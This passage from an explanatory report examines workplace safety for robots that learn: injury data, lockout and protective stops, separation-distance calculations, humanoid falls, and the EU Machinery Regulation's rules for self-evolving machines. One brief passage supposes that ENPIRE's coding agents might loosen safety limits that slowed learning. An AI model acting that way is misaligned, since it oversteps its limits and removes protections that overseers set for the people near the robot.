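Reviewers could tell whether the robot had power in 724 of the claims, and it did in 522 of them. Switching it off would not have prevented the other 202, and may not have prevented all of the 522. More than a fifth of all claims came from overexertion, which includes lifting parts and repeating the same movement while loading a robot. People working around a small arm may be more likely to get back pain, which cut short Google's hockey and walking experiments, than to be hit by the arm.

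Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but the claims don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so the drop could also come from changes in who worked with them.

Hands need particular protection. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* examined 77 accidents that US employers reported as severe between 2015 and 2022. It recommends collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. A sensor that stops the robot when someone approaches the bench may not detect a hand already inside the workspace.

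### Few records of robots that learn

Nearly all this evidence comes from conventional factory robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* similarly found that more than 95% of 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019 were in manufacturing. An injury from a learning robot would also be hard to find in official statistics. The US coding system had no separate category for robots, so Layne had to search the written descriptions by keyword.

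Two lawsuits from 2025 are sometimes mentioned in discussions of humanoid safety, but neither describes an accident during robot learning. In one, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025), a technician says that a FANUC arm knocked him out during maintenance, while he and an engineer were taking it apart. The arm was a conventional factory robot, not one of Tesla's humanoids.

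The other case does concern humanoids. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) summarises a claim by a former engineer at Figure, who says the company fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a skull. The claim concerns what the robots could do and does not report an actual injury. The danger, if real, would matter in both training and ordinary use, but the claim provides no accident rate for either.

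### Stopping the arm before reaching in

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) updated ISO 10218, the main international standard for factory robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and other equipment around the arm (ISO, 2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011.

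Two kinds of stop in the standard are useful during a reset. A protective stop halts the arm when, for example, somebody opens a gate. A monitored standstill leaves the motors powered but stops the arm if it moves. Both allow a quick restart, so they suit a person who has to reset the scene every minute.

Lockout is more thorough. The person cuts the power and padlocks the switch so nobody else can turn the robot back on. Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work inside a robot's enclosure. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) reports similar advice to stay out of the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power.

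Lockout is impractical when resets are frequent. If locking out and restarting the robot took one minute per reset, 456 resets would add 7.6 hours to FIND's six-hour run, while 30 would add half an hour. Fewer resets therefore make lockout easier to use, and this may protect people more than the reduction in entries itself. That added protection is lost if the person skips lockout because the job will take only a few seconds.

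Somebody may also have to stand near a moving arm, for instance to correct it during an attempt. The standard provides for an enabling device, usually a switch that lets the robot move only while the person holds it down. Letting go of a joystick used for takeovers may instead return control to the policy, so an operator who drops it in surprise needs a separate way to stop the robot.

### Which protections depend on the policy?

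A factory robot usually repeats a programmed path, so engineers can check beforehand where it will go. A learning robot may move differently after every update. The table shows which protections still work for learning robots and which need extra care.

| Protection | How it works | Does it depend on the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Cuts power until the person removes the lock | No |
| Fence and interlocked gate | Stops the arm when the gate opens | No, if the fence is beyond the arm's full reach |
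| Monitored standstill | Checks that the arm stays still | No |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops the arm as a person approaches | Only if the distance is based on its usual movements |
| Force limit | Limits how hard the arm can push | Partly, because the arm may pick up something sharp |
| Learned risk critic | Predicts which actions are dangerous | Yes, because it learns from the robot's experience |

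The "no" entries assume that the policy cannot change or bypass the safety controls. A limit written into the training program can fail if the program fails. ISO 10218 also sets performance and fault-detection requirements for safety functions that ordinary research code may not meet.

The required distance from a moving arm shows how an assumption about the policy can cause trouble. In simplified form, it is

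D = v_hand · (t_react + t_stop) + v_arm · t_react + d_stop

Here v_hand and v_arm are the speeds of the hand and arm, t_react is the time before braking starts, t_stop is the braking time, and d_stop is how far the arm travels while braking. Suppose a trained policy usually moves the arm at 0.25 metres per second, the hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm slows by 5 metres per second every second. The required distance is about 27 cm. If an exploring policy moves the arm at 1 metre per second, the distance rises to 68 cm, so an engineer who had measured only the usual movements would let people stand much too close.

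The solution is to calculate the distance using a speed limit that the safety controller enforces, whatever speed the policy commands. Slower movement also reduces the force of a collision, because the same arm has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy at a quarter of the speed.

ENPIRE's cap on gripper force doesn't limit how hard the forearm can hit somebody. Even a limit on the whole arm may not be enough if the gripper is holding a screwdriver, because a modest force on a sharp point can cause a wound. ISO therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and treats only a complete application as collaborative. An arm that is safe around people while moving foam blocks may not be safe once it learns to handle knives.

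### A balancing robot falls when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safer to approach, although engineers still have to prevent a raised arm from sagging. But a humanoid needs power to stay upright. If a 60 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules. An arm with 10 kg moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy.

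IEEE (2025), the engineering association, concluded in a study of humanoid standards that most existing rules assume a robot is fixed or stable without active balancing. BSI, Britain's standards body, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that a third standard that might otherwise apply doesn't cover factories.

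ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap, and it had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under human control. A second part will cover how companies install and use these balancing robots.

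Until then, laboratories have to find their own way to stop a humanoid safely. If the robot hangs from a frame, it can lose power without falling on anybody, so the frame that protects it during early training can also protect the person who resets it. Once the robot walks freely, people need either enough distance from it or a way to make it sit or lie down before they approach.

### Europe's rules for machines that keep learning

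The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) directly addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour". According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, it replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some provisions, though, such as those on the bodies that assess machines, already apply.

The regulation allows a machine's behaviour to change within limits. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. During learning, neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. Before selling the machine or putting it into service, the manufacturer must also assess foreseeable dangers from the way its behaviour is meant to develop.

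The limit on movement suits robot learning because engineers can confine an arm to a box above the bench without predicting every movement inside it. The limit on the task is harder to interpret, since much of what an exploring robot does may not help with the task. Knocking a plug off the socket could count as part of learning to insert it, but throwing the plug across the room probably should not. A manufacturer would have to define which actions count as part of the task before practice begins.

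ENPIRE raises a different problem because its coding agents help write the safety limits. A company could have people check those limits and lock them before the robot starts to practise, as Xiao and colleagues describe for the second stage. Letting an agent loosen a limit that slowed learning would conflict with the regulation if the change created a danger.

The strictest rules apply when machine learning itself performs a safety function. Such systems are on a list of high-risk products that need an outside assessment. A policy that learns to insert plugs would not be listed merely because it learns, but a learned risk critic probably would be if a company relied on it to keep the arm away from people's hands. A fixed fence or speed limit avoids this requirement and protects people more reliably.

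The regulation requires designers to limit the need for people to intervene, and to make any remaining intervention easy and safe. The machine must have a way to isolate it from its power, with a lock if someone could otherwise reconnect it unnoticed. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The regulation also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is a problem for systems that depend on an operator watching for a rare mistake.

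The detailed rules for AI are still changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, says the change was contentious for a long time. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply from January 2027, but manufacturers don't yet have agreed European standards showing how to meet them for AI.

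### Are research laboratories covered?

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". An experimental robot built for one project would probably be excluded. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a commercial arm that a laboratory buys and adapts, and a permanent fleet that trains policies for a company's products would be hard to describe as temporary.

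The regulation treats a company that builds a robot for its own use as the manufacturer, so the company must assess the robot's risks. Staff keep some protection even under the research exclusion, because EU countries can set their own rules for the safe use of machinery at work.

ISO 10218 can apply to some laboratories. It covers industrial workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Its second part excludes medical uses but does not count laboratory automation as one. A company's robot laboratory could fit this description, but it is less clear that a university laboratory with visiting students would. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A laboratory outside its scope can still use the same stops and limits.

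The standard does not cover homes. It is written for workplaces where operators can be trained and an employer can keep other people away. Neither condition can be assumed in a kitchen, where a child may reach for a dropped spoon while the robot is selecting its next action.
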